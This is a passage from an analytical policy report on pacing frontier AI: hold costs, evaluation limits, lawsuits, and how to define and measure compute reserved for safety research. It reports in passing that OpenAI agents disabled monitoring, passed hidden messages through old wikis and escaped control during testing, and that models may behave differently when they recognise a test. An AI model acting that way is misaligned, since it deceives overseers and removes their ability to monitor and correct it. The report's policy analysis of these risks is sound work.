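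*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop it safely.

Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Hot Air's summary, the government could block release, training or internal deployment if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer whose model reached one would have to show matching improvements in safety and security.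 Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei opposes doing this with no human involvement. Under his plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. WPXI reports some evidence for his concern: METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the acceleration coming from AI.

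Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

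Outsiders cannot check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic set the original training date, will choose the new one, and decides what counts as exempt safety work during the 14 days. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Dean and Larsen propose job records that would let an auditor check the 14-day wait, but someone would still have to judge which jobs were really for safety.

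Anthropic had also been promoting a draft bill with much narrower powers. By Tech Trenches' account of the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An evaluator who found a leaky test environment could rarely prove anything so specific before an accident.

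#### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules made for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write those rules and keep others out. He also objects, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI. The New Indian Express connects the first complaint to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

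Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. The law in his November outline would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Tech Trenches replies that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting as those companies, with a fraction of their money.

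The objection is stronger for some of these rules than for others. An embedded team costs roughly the same at a rich company as at a poor one, so it burdens a challenger more unless a levy based on spending funds it. The waiting period could burden the leader more, but only if the law compares each new model with the best in the industry. The leader would then have to wait after every large advance, while a challenger still catching up would seldom have to wait, because it has no model much more capable than those already in use. If the law instead compares each model with the company's own previous one, a fast-improving challenger would wait constantly.

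Other critics want Amodei to go much further. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### The cost of a 14-day hold

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts one use of a new model and leaves the chips running. A hold that stopped every chip at the example facility for the same period would cost

100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million accelerator-hours.

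That is about $101 million at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. The real price depends on the chip and the contract. The total cost would be $67 million at $2 per hour and $168 million at $5.

No sensible authority would shut down the whole site because of one model. Customers could keep using older models, and the operator could use most of the chips taken off a training run for other work.

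| What stops for 14 days | Idle accelerator-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip at the facility | 33.6 million | $101 million |
| One training run on 50,000 chips | 16.8 million | $50 million |
| The same run, with 80 percent of its chips moved to other work after one day | 4.3 million | $13 million |
| Internal use of one new model, with the older model taking its place | Close to zero | Close to zero |

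In the third case, all 50,000 chips are idle for a day, and 10,000 stay idle for the remaining 13 days. The developer might use the other 40,000 to serve customers or run planned safety experiments early. This work may be worth less to the developer than the training run, in which case the table leaves out part of the loss.

A hold can reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 14-day hold uses up about 15 percent of a three-month lead. The developer loses much less if its competitors face similar holds, which is one reason a company might accept a law requiring them but refuse to stop alone.

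### Why a pass is weak evidence

Evaluators learn much less from seeing a model fail to break into a secure system than from seeing it succeed, because a success shows that the model can do it.

Tests cover only a small sample of the situations a model will meet, and people write them based on guesses about what might go wrong. An evaluator could have run a standard hacking test 100,000 times without learning that OpenAI's agents might pass messages through old wikis.

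The result also depends on how much effort the evaluator makes. If a model succeeds at a particular attack in 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator who lets it try ten times has about an 18 percent chance of seeing a success, while one who allows 200 attempts has about a 98 percent chance. Two honest teams could therefore report opposite results for the same model. Better elicitation might raise the success rate, and a determined criminal may spend longer on elicitation than the evaluator did. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

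Sometimes evaluators cannot reach a conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the people testing GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A law should specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Work would stay on hold if the developer had to prove the model safe, but would resume if the authority had to prove it dangerous. With present tests, the first rule could stop nearly every frontier model and the second almost none. An authority could instead approve limited use, perhaps by a small team on closely monitored systems, and widen the approval as evidence accumulated.

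### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An evaluator can also reject a company's argument without finding a dangerous model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report, using some non-public material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

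Many of the problems were in a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The broader argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

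METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by then it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

This would put an authority in an awkward position, because stopping a model that the reviewer considers low-risk seems excessive, but accepting the report would reward a poor argument. The authority could let the work continue and give the developer a month to make a better case. However, the absence of public reports became evidence only after Anthropic released the model. METR would not have had that evidence at a hold point before internal deployment, and the same review might then have justified a delay.

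METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could compare them. A company less willing to invite criticism could make the reviewer's job much harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

### Suing the developer afterwards

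On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July. IBTimes UK noted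 that no court had yet ruled on either claim.

California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations differently. The state's other requests could cost OpenAI far more. It wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could create hold points for one company without a new law.

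Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier, seeking to suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they are building.

Lawsuits can address conduct that no regulator thought to prohibit, and the threat of being sued gives developers a reason to be careful. But courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets. Amodei argues for both liability and regulation, and says that a developer who obeys an AI safety law should still be liable for carelessness. Zvi agrees on both points.

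Bonta's case also relies partly on what OpenAI disclosed about itself, including that agents disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less or keep fewer records. Mandatory incident reports would make that harder, and so would letting evaluators search the original records without waiting for the company to write up its own failures.

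## What the reserved share is a share of

A rule that reserves compute for safety research needs more than a percentage, because a company could keep a promise of 20 percent with very different amounts of work. Whoever writes the rule has to define the base, meaning the total that the percentage applies to, and decide whether it grows as the company adds chips. They also have to choose a unit, such as accelerator-hours or dollars, and a period over which the company must reach the percentage. The best-known promise of this kind did not specify most of these terms.

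### OpenAI's pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

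"To date" fixed the base at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI obtained later would not count. "Secured" is less precise, because it could mean only chips already running or also include chips under contract for later delivery. Including contracted chips can make the base much larger. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in Anthropic's share prospectus to roughly $800 billion. That is about 90 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, though some of the deals run to 2036.

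The four years are ambiguous too. The sentence quoted above could mean that OpenAI would supply the compute over four years. In the subtitle of the same announcement, four years is the deadline for solving the problem, and no period is given for supplying the compute.

The pledge was also not limited to the new team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It described the effort as an addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that the existing work would not count towards the 20 percent.

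Descriptions of the pledge soon left out these details. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" and referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". A reader of either version could reasonably have expected OpenAI to reserve a fifth of a growing supply of compute.

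In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said its managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

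Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, but one said it had been there from the start.

One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose the example facility of 100,000 accelerators is everything a company has secured on the day it makes the pledge.

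| What the company supplies | Accelerator-hours in the first ten months | Accelerator-hours over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips every year | 146 million | 701 million |
| 5% of the original chips every year | 36.5 million | 175 million |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 7.3 million | 175 million |
| 20% of the whole fleet, which doubles each year | 146 million | 2,628 million |

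Superalignment lasted about ten months. In that time, a company supplying 20 percent every year would have provided 20 times as much compute as one saving most of its share for the end, yet the second company could still claim to be on schedule. Over the full four years, 20 percent of a fleet that doubles annually would be 15 times as much compute as 5 percent a year of the original fleet.

There is strong evidence that the team got far less compute than outsiders expected. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise as worded is weaker, because the wording allowed for late delivery and for other teams to use the compute. The repeated refusals make it hard to believe that OpenAI was following a plan to deliver later. Still, if the four years were the period for supplying the compute, they do not end until July 2027.

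### The restatement and what came after

The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in August 2024 Altman reaffirmed a commitment to dedicate at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety measures. He presented this as the same pledge, but it differs in two ways. "Safety measures" could include the product work that the 2023 announcement treated as separate, which would make the target easier to reach. But the new wording omits "to date", so the amount of compute required would grow with OpenAI's total and could mean far more chips.

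Later statements are only indirect evidence of whether OpenAI has met either version. In February 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that long-term, foundational research took "the majority of our compute and investment", but he did not separate out safety research. That April, The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reported Altman's explanation for why so many safety researchers had left. He said his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, which does not show how much compute safety research received.

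*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. The next day, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute needs.

Monitoring overhead is a percentage of the compute used by the work being monitored. If the overhead is 20 percent, monitoring work that runs on 50,000 chips takes another 10,000. Those 10,000 chips are 17 percent of the 60,000 used for both, and 10 percent of a site with 100,000. OpenAI could fairly count this monitoring as a safety measure under Altman's wording, but it is very different from basic research on controlling superintelligence.

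### A fixed base or a growing one

If a company sets aside 20 percent of today's chips for safety research and its fleet doubles every year, the reserved share falls to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three, even though the company has kept its promise. If the fleet doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model, the share falls to 5 percent within a year.

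Actual spending on compute can grow that fast. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were 300 percent higher than a year earlier, or four times as high. A promise of 20 percent of the earlier quarter's spending would have equaled 5 percent of the later quarter's.

A growing base avoids this but requires safety researchers to use much more compute every year. If the example facility's compute doubled annually, the reserved share would go from 175 million accelerator-hours in the first year to about 1.4 billion in the fourth. The company also would not know the exact amount in advance, because the facility's total compute depends on when new chips arrive.

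One compromise is to reserve 20 percent of the previous year's total, which is known and may already have been audited. That still falls well short of 20 percent of current spending when spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Twenty percent of that is $1.46 billion. If Anthropic spends no more in the second half of 2026 than it did in the first, its total for the year will be $17.9 billion, and the reserved amount will be about 8 percent of it. Recalculating the base every quarter would keep the share much closer to 20 percent.

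### When the company has to reach the percentage

A fifth of a year's compute is equivalent to running the whole facility for 73 days. Under an annual rule, a developer could run most of its safety experiments during a quiet period and almost none in the months before a major release, when the results might change its plans. A quarterly minimum of 43.8 million accelerator-hours would prevent the most extreme cases.

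A weekly minimum would probably be too strict. Experiments come in bursts, so researchers would run unnecessary jobs to fill the quota. A short period also stops a developer from doing extra safety work early and less later. In Gan's model, that schedule is more effective than an even share that costs customers the same. A quarterly rule could let developers carry forward credit for exceeding the minimum, but not borrow from future quarters, because borrowing would again let them keep postponing the work they promised.

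### Which uses of compute count

The table below applies 20 percent to three possible bases at the example facility. Research compute covers both capability and safety research.

| Base | Accelerator-hours a year | 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 876 million | 175.2 million |
| All compute except chips standing idle (7%) | 814.7 million | 162.9 million |
| Research compute | 481.8 million | 96.4 million |

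The difference between the largest and smallest of these requirements is equivalent to 9,000 chips running all year. Research compute is a reasonable base if the aim is to stop safety research from falling too far behind capability research, because it allows a direct comparison of the two, and the number of customers is irrelevant to that aim. Using all compute as the base has the practical advantage that the developer gains nothing by relabelling a research job as a customer's.

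The boundary between research and product development is already hard to draw. While Chen was saying that foundational research used most of OpenAI's compute, ten current and former employees told The Irish Times that the company was moving resources from experimental work to improving ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true if improving the models behind a product counts as research. A company required to reserve a share of its research compute for safety would have good reason to call the same work product development, because that would reduce the amount it had to reserve.

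Measuring the share against compute in use has a different flaw, because a developer can raise its safety share by idling other chips, without doing any more safety research. Suppose the example facility stops all capability research and leaves those 50,000 chips idle. Safety research still has its 5,000 chips, but they are now 10 percent of the chips in use instead of 5 percent.

#### Anthropic's accounts

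Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allows a rough calculation for a real company. Anthropic filed it with the American securities regulator on 26 October, and its cover warns that the information is incomplete and may change. Anthropic reports the cost of serving paying customers, but the figures below for free users, and for what remains after them, are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

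| Base | First half of 2025 | 20 percent of it | First half of 2026 | 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $0.47 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.79 billion |
| Without paying customers | $1.31 billion | $0.26 billion | $6.57 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Without paying customers or free users | $1.20 billion | $0.24 billion | $5.93 billion | $1.19 billion |

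Leaving out both kinds of user would have cut the requirement by about half in early 2025 and by a third in early 2026. The 2026 cut would have been about $600 million over six months, with free users accounting for up to $128 million of it. Serving free users is hardly research, but because they pay nothing, their use does not appear with the cost of serving paying customers.

Anthropic's own use of Claude, which the last row still includes, is the hardest part to classify. Anthropic does not publish a separate figure for it. If internal use made up a quarter of the $5.93 billion, removing it would lower the 2026 requirement from $1.19 billion to $0.89 billion. But researchers use Claude to write code for the next Claude, so a base that excluded all internal use would miss a growing part of capability research. Other internal use, such as drafting contracts, is not capability research. Sorting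 internal use by purpose is therefore more sensible than including or excluding all of it, though it creates more work for whoever checks the records.

The share of compute used for research can also change quickly without any change in the rule. Gan collects outside estimates that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A 20 percent share of research compute would therefore have equalled about 15 percent of the company's total in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. These figures are approximate because the estimates measure dollars and include some safety work.

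### Hours, operations, money or power

The example facility has only one kind of chip, but real fleets mix generations. Suppose instead that it has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones. Each old chip runs at a quarter of the speed of a new one, draws half the power and rents for $1 an hour instead of $3. The developer gives safety researchers all the old chips and none of the new ones.

| Unit | Safety researchers' share |
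|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 20% |
| Power | 11.1% |
| Money | 7.7% |
| Operations at peak speed | 5.9% |

The developer can claim a 20 percent share, measured in accelerator-hours, even though the researchers have less than 6 percent of the site's computing power. The researchers may also be unable to run the newest models if the old chips have too little memory.

Counting the operations that chips actually perform would solve the problem of old chips, but a safety team that mostly runs finished models to see how they behave would use a lot of hardware and get credit for little of it. A chip producing text usually performs fewer operations an hour than one doing pre-training, because it spends more of its time moving data to and from memory.

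Accountants already track money, which makes it a convenient measure of the share, but prices vary. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has, and this capacity typically costs more per unit. If a developer paid double for the safety team's chips and the normal price for everyone else's, 20 percent of the money would buy only 11 percent of the accelerator-hours. Spending is also awkward to compare across companies, because one that rents chips records the rent while one that owns them spreads the purchase price over several years.

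Power is the easiest of the four to measure for a whole site. But an electricity meter at the gate doesn't show whose job used the power, so it is better for checking the total than for measuring the reserved share.

The least bad unit is probably the accelerator-hour weighted by each chip's peak speed. The 20,000 old chips would then count as 5,000 new ones, and the whole fleet as 85,000. To reach 20 percent, the developer would have to supply the equivalent of 17,000 new chips, for example all the old chips plus 12,000 new ones. The weights ignore memory and network speed, so researchers would still need some right to refuse hardware they couldn't use.

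### Other promises and proposals

Published percentages are often shares of such different totals that comparing them directly is misleading. The table below restates several of them for the example facility, using ordinary accelerator-hours and a single kind of chip.

| Promise, proposal or estimate | Share | Base | Accelerator-hours a year at the example facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date | 8.8 million to 175.2 million in the first year |
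| Altman, August 2024 | At least 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | 175.2 million |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | 160.6 million |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | All compute | 219 million |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5% to 10% moved to safety | OpenAI's compute | 43.8 million to 87.6 million, added to the existing amount |
| Anthropic, one week of 2026 | About 6% | Research compute | 28.9 million |

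As Gan summarises it, the proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This sounds the most demanding of the proposals, but a third of research compute at the example facility is less than a fifth of all its compute. Which of the two amounts is larger can change even within one company. On the Tom's Hardware estimates, a third of Anthropic's research and internal compute came to $0.40 billion in the first half of 2025, less than the $0.47 billion for a fifth of all its compute. A year later the third was larger, at $1.98 billion against $1.79 billion.

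Bengio and colleagues' share is also a share of money, and research budgets pay for people as well as chips. A laboratory that spent $700 million on research compute and $300 million on researchers could reach a third by spending $300 million on safety staff and only about $33 million on compute for them. That might support theoretical work well, but it would do little for anyone who needed to train a large model. Including "ethical use" broadens the category further, since it could cover work on bias or privacy that has little to do with losing control of AI.

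OpenAI reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that it was moving 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. That figure is an increase, so the total share depends on how much compute safety work already had. If it had 5 percent, as in the example, the new share would be between 10 and 15 percent. If it had almost none, the new share would be about 5 to 10 percent, at most half of what Altman promised in 2024.

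### A reserved share with a base in law

The Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress created in 1982, requires each US federal agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research to reserve a minimum percentage of that spending for small businesses. Congress set the minimum at 3.2 percent from the 2017 fiscal year.

The law defines the base as everything the agency commits to research and development during the year, minus the amount for work that its own employees do in government-run facilities. Some agencies can also leave out particular programmes. An agency with a $1 billion research budget and $400 million of in-house work therefore has a base of $600 million, and must spend 3.2% of it, or $19.2 million, with small businesses. Without the subtraction, it would have to spend $32 million. Every $100 million that the agency classifies as in-house lowers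 that requirement by $3.2 million.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Small Business Research Programs* that 8 of the 11 participating agencies had not consistently met the spending requirement between 2006 and 2011. It also found that agencies had not fully listed and explained the programmes they excluded from the base, as they were supposed to, which made it difficult to check their totals.

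The agency also can't know the exact base until the year ends, because the base is the total it commits over the whole year. An agency that aims for exactly 3.2 percent can fall short if its research budget grows late in the year. A developer whose new chips arrived early would have the same problem, and could protect itself by aiming a little above the minimum.

An AI developer would have more opportunity to shrink its base than these agencies did, because its job records are private while federal budgets are largely public. That makes the agencies' record discouraging, but it was possible to count the agencies that fell short because the law gave the auditors a total to check. No one at OpenAI gave the Superalignment team such a total. A compute rule could adopt the reporting requirement almost unchanged, requiring developers to list every use of chips they left out of the base, with the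 accelerator-hours and the reason.

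## What counts as safety research

A developer that knows its base must still decide which jobs count towards the reserved share. Safety research has no standard definition. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own and refine it over several rounds of labelling articles, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*.

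The natural way to define safety research is by its purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts a project as part of the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper adds that people in the field use a narrower idea in practice and often treat research that fits this definition as marginal. Purpose is also a weak test for a rule that reserves compute for safety research, because developers state the purpose themselves and can claim a safety purpose for almost any project.

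Classifying research by its effect is no easier. Nobody knows what an experiment will show before running it, and one result can make a model both safer and more capable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and notes that safety and capability research have no clear boundary. Capability gains that come out of safety work are usually called spillover.

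### Five kinds of work

Training from human feedback serves both safety and commercial purposes. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique to make models safer, but it also makes them more helpful, and developers now use it on the products they sell. Work on improving human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' review, with 31 of the 80 papers.

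If a rule counted all alignment training as safety research, a developer could count a routine stage of product development toward its reserved safety compute. The rule could instead count only experiments on how people might supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. These experiments would still partly serve product development, since better supervision also trains a better model. Alignment work can also increase one danger while reducing another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for aligning a model may make it more dangerous in the hands of malicious people.

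Interpretability, with 19 of the 80 papers, has a stronger claim to count as safety research. Its tools translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand, which may reveal a plan that does not appear in the model's answers. But an engineer can use the same tools to find out why a model keeps making arithmetic errors. Goodfire's job at OpenAI includes helping to fix unwanted behaviour during training, and whether that is safety work depends on the behaviour.

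Capability tests are useful to both safety and product teams. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model is dangerous and also that it is good with software. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a safety assessment may rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. Elicitation, the use of tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, is harder to classify than the test itself because the same methods would work for a customer. A rule could count tests as safety research if they inform a decision about safeguards, and stop counting the work once staff train the model to score higher.

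Monitoring deployed models protects people, but researchers usually learn little from it. At the example facility, a monitoring overhead like OpenAI's could take up 10,000 chips, twice the 5 percent minimum that AI Futures Project would start with. If monitoring counted toward that minimum, a developer could comply without doing any research. A separate minimum for monitoring would avoid this. Research into better monitors, however, would qualify as safety research under almost any definition.

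People disagree most about whether security counts. Delaney and colleagues leave measures against model theft out of their definition, while Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, treat a model's resistance to malicious users as part of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would keep the two fields apart because they need different methods, such as alignment for safety and cryptography for security. For a compute rule, it matters more whether the developer would have done the work anyway. Developers already have good reason to guard model weights, which are among their most valuable property, but good security also protects the public because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

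These choices can change the reported share more than moving chips would. Suppose the example facility's 5,000 safety chips do interpretability and testing, while other chips already do the work listed in the lower rows. All the numbers except the monitoring figure are invented.

| What the definition includes | Chips counted | Share of the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities | 5,000 | 5% |
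| The above and training from human feedback | 9,000 | 9% |
| The above and security | 10,000 | 10% |
| The above and running monitors | 20,000 | 20% |

Under the broadest definition, the developer would reach the 20 percent that Altman promised in 2024 without moving a single chip.

### Measuring the border

Ren and colleagues tried to distinguish safety research from capabilities research by measurement rather than argument. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, made this easy because any more capable model would score higher on them.

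The study began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, gave the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

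Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

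| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
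| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. The correlation also depended on the formula used for scoring. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with capability by one common measure and 20.1 percent by another.

Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on the habit of labelling whatever safety teams produce as safety research, on companies' public relations, and on researchers' need for grants. A compute quota would give companies another reason to label work as safety research.

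The study is good evidence against using a rising benchmark score to show that a project was safety research, but it is much less useful for classifying the project itself. A high correlation between benchmark scores and general capability shows that more capable models score better, but a team could still raise the score by a method that does nothing for capability. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, including interpretability, so their method is little help in classifying interpretability work.

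Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. If a law set a maximum correlation, whether a benchmark met it would therefore depend on the scoring formula and the models tested.

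R-Judge's headline score was also easy to game. A program that labeled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

Benchmarks for AI agents give some support to the negative correlations in the 2024 study. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, several of which provide preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

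### Counting papers

Counting publications is another way to estimate how much safety research gets done. An early ETO study put safety at 2 percent of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data to the end of 2023, found that safety research had grown fast from that small base.

More recent counts are higher. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a wider set of conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and includes research on the reliability of products already in use.

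| Count | Period | Safety's share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019 to 2026 | 4.2% (0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 so far) |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2025 | 6.4% (0.5% in 2020) |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

The growth looks real, since two separate counts show it, but the total depends heavily on the definition of safety research. *Whose Safety?* counts 1,282 safety papers in 2025 and another 1,213 on AI ethics, so including ethics would nearly double the total.

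These percentages are a poor guide to compute use. Suppose a laboratory publishes nine safety papers that used 10,000 accelerator-hours each and one capability paper that used 5 million. Safety would account for 90 percent of its papers but less than 2 percent of the compute used for them.

An area of safety work can produce few papers and still need a lot of compute. Monitoring and control, meaning methods for limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developer, account for 62 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, or under 3 percent. But monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's compute needs.

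Companies also choose what to publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified 59 OpenAI posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, and found that safety's share of Anthropic's output had fallen. A reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. Another objected that the companies rarely publish what makes their frontier models more capable, so safety can make up much of their published research while using a small part of their compute. Companies keep some safety work private too, for example when publishing it would teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

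### Four ways to settle the border

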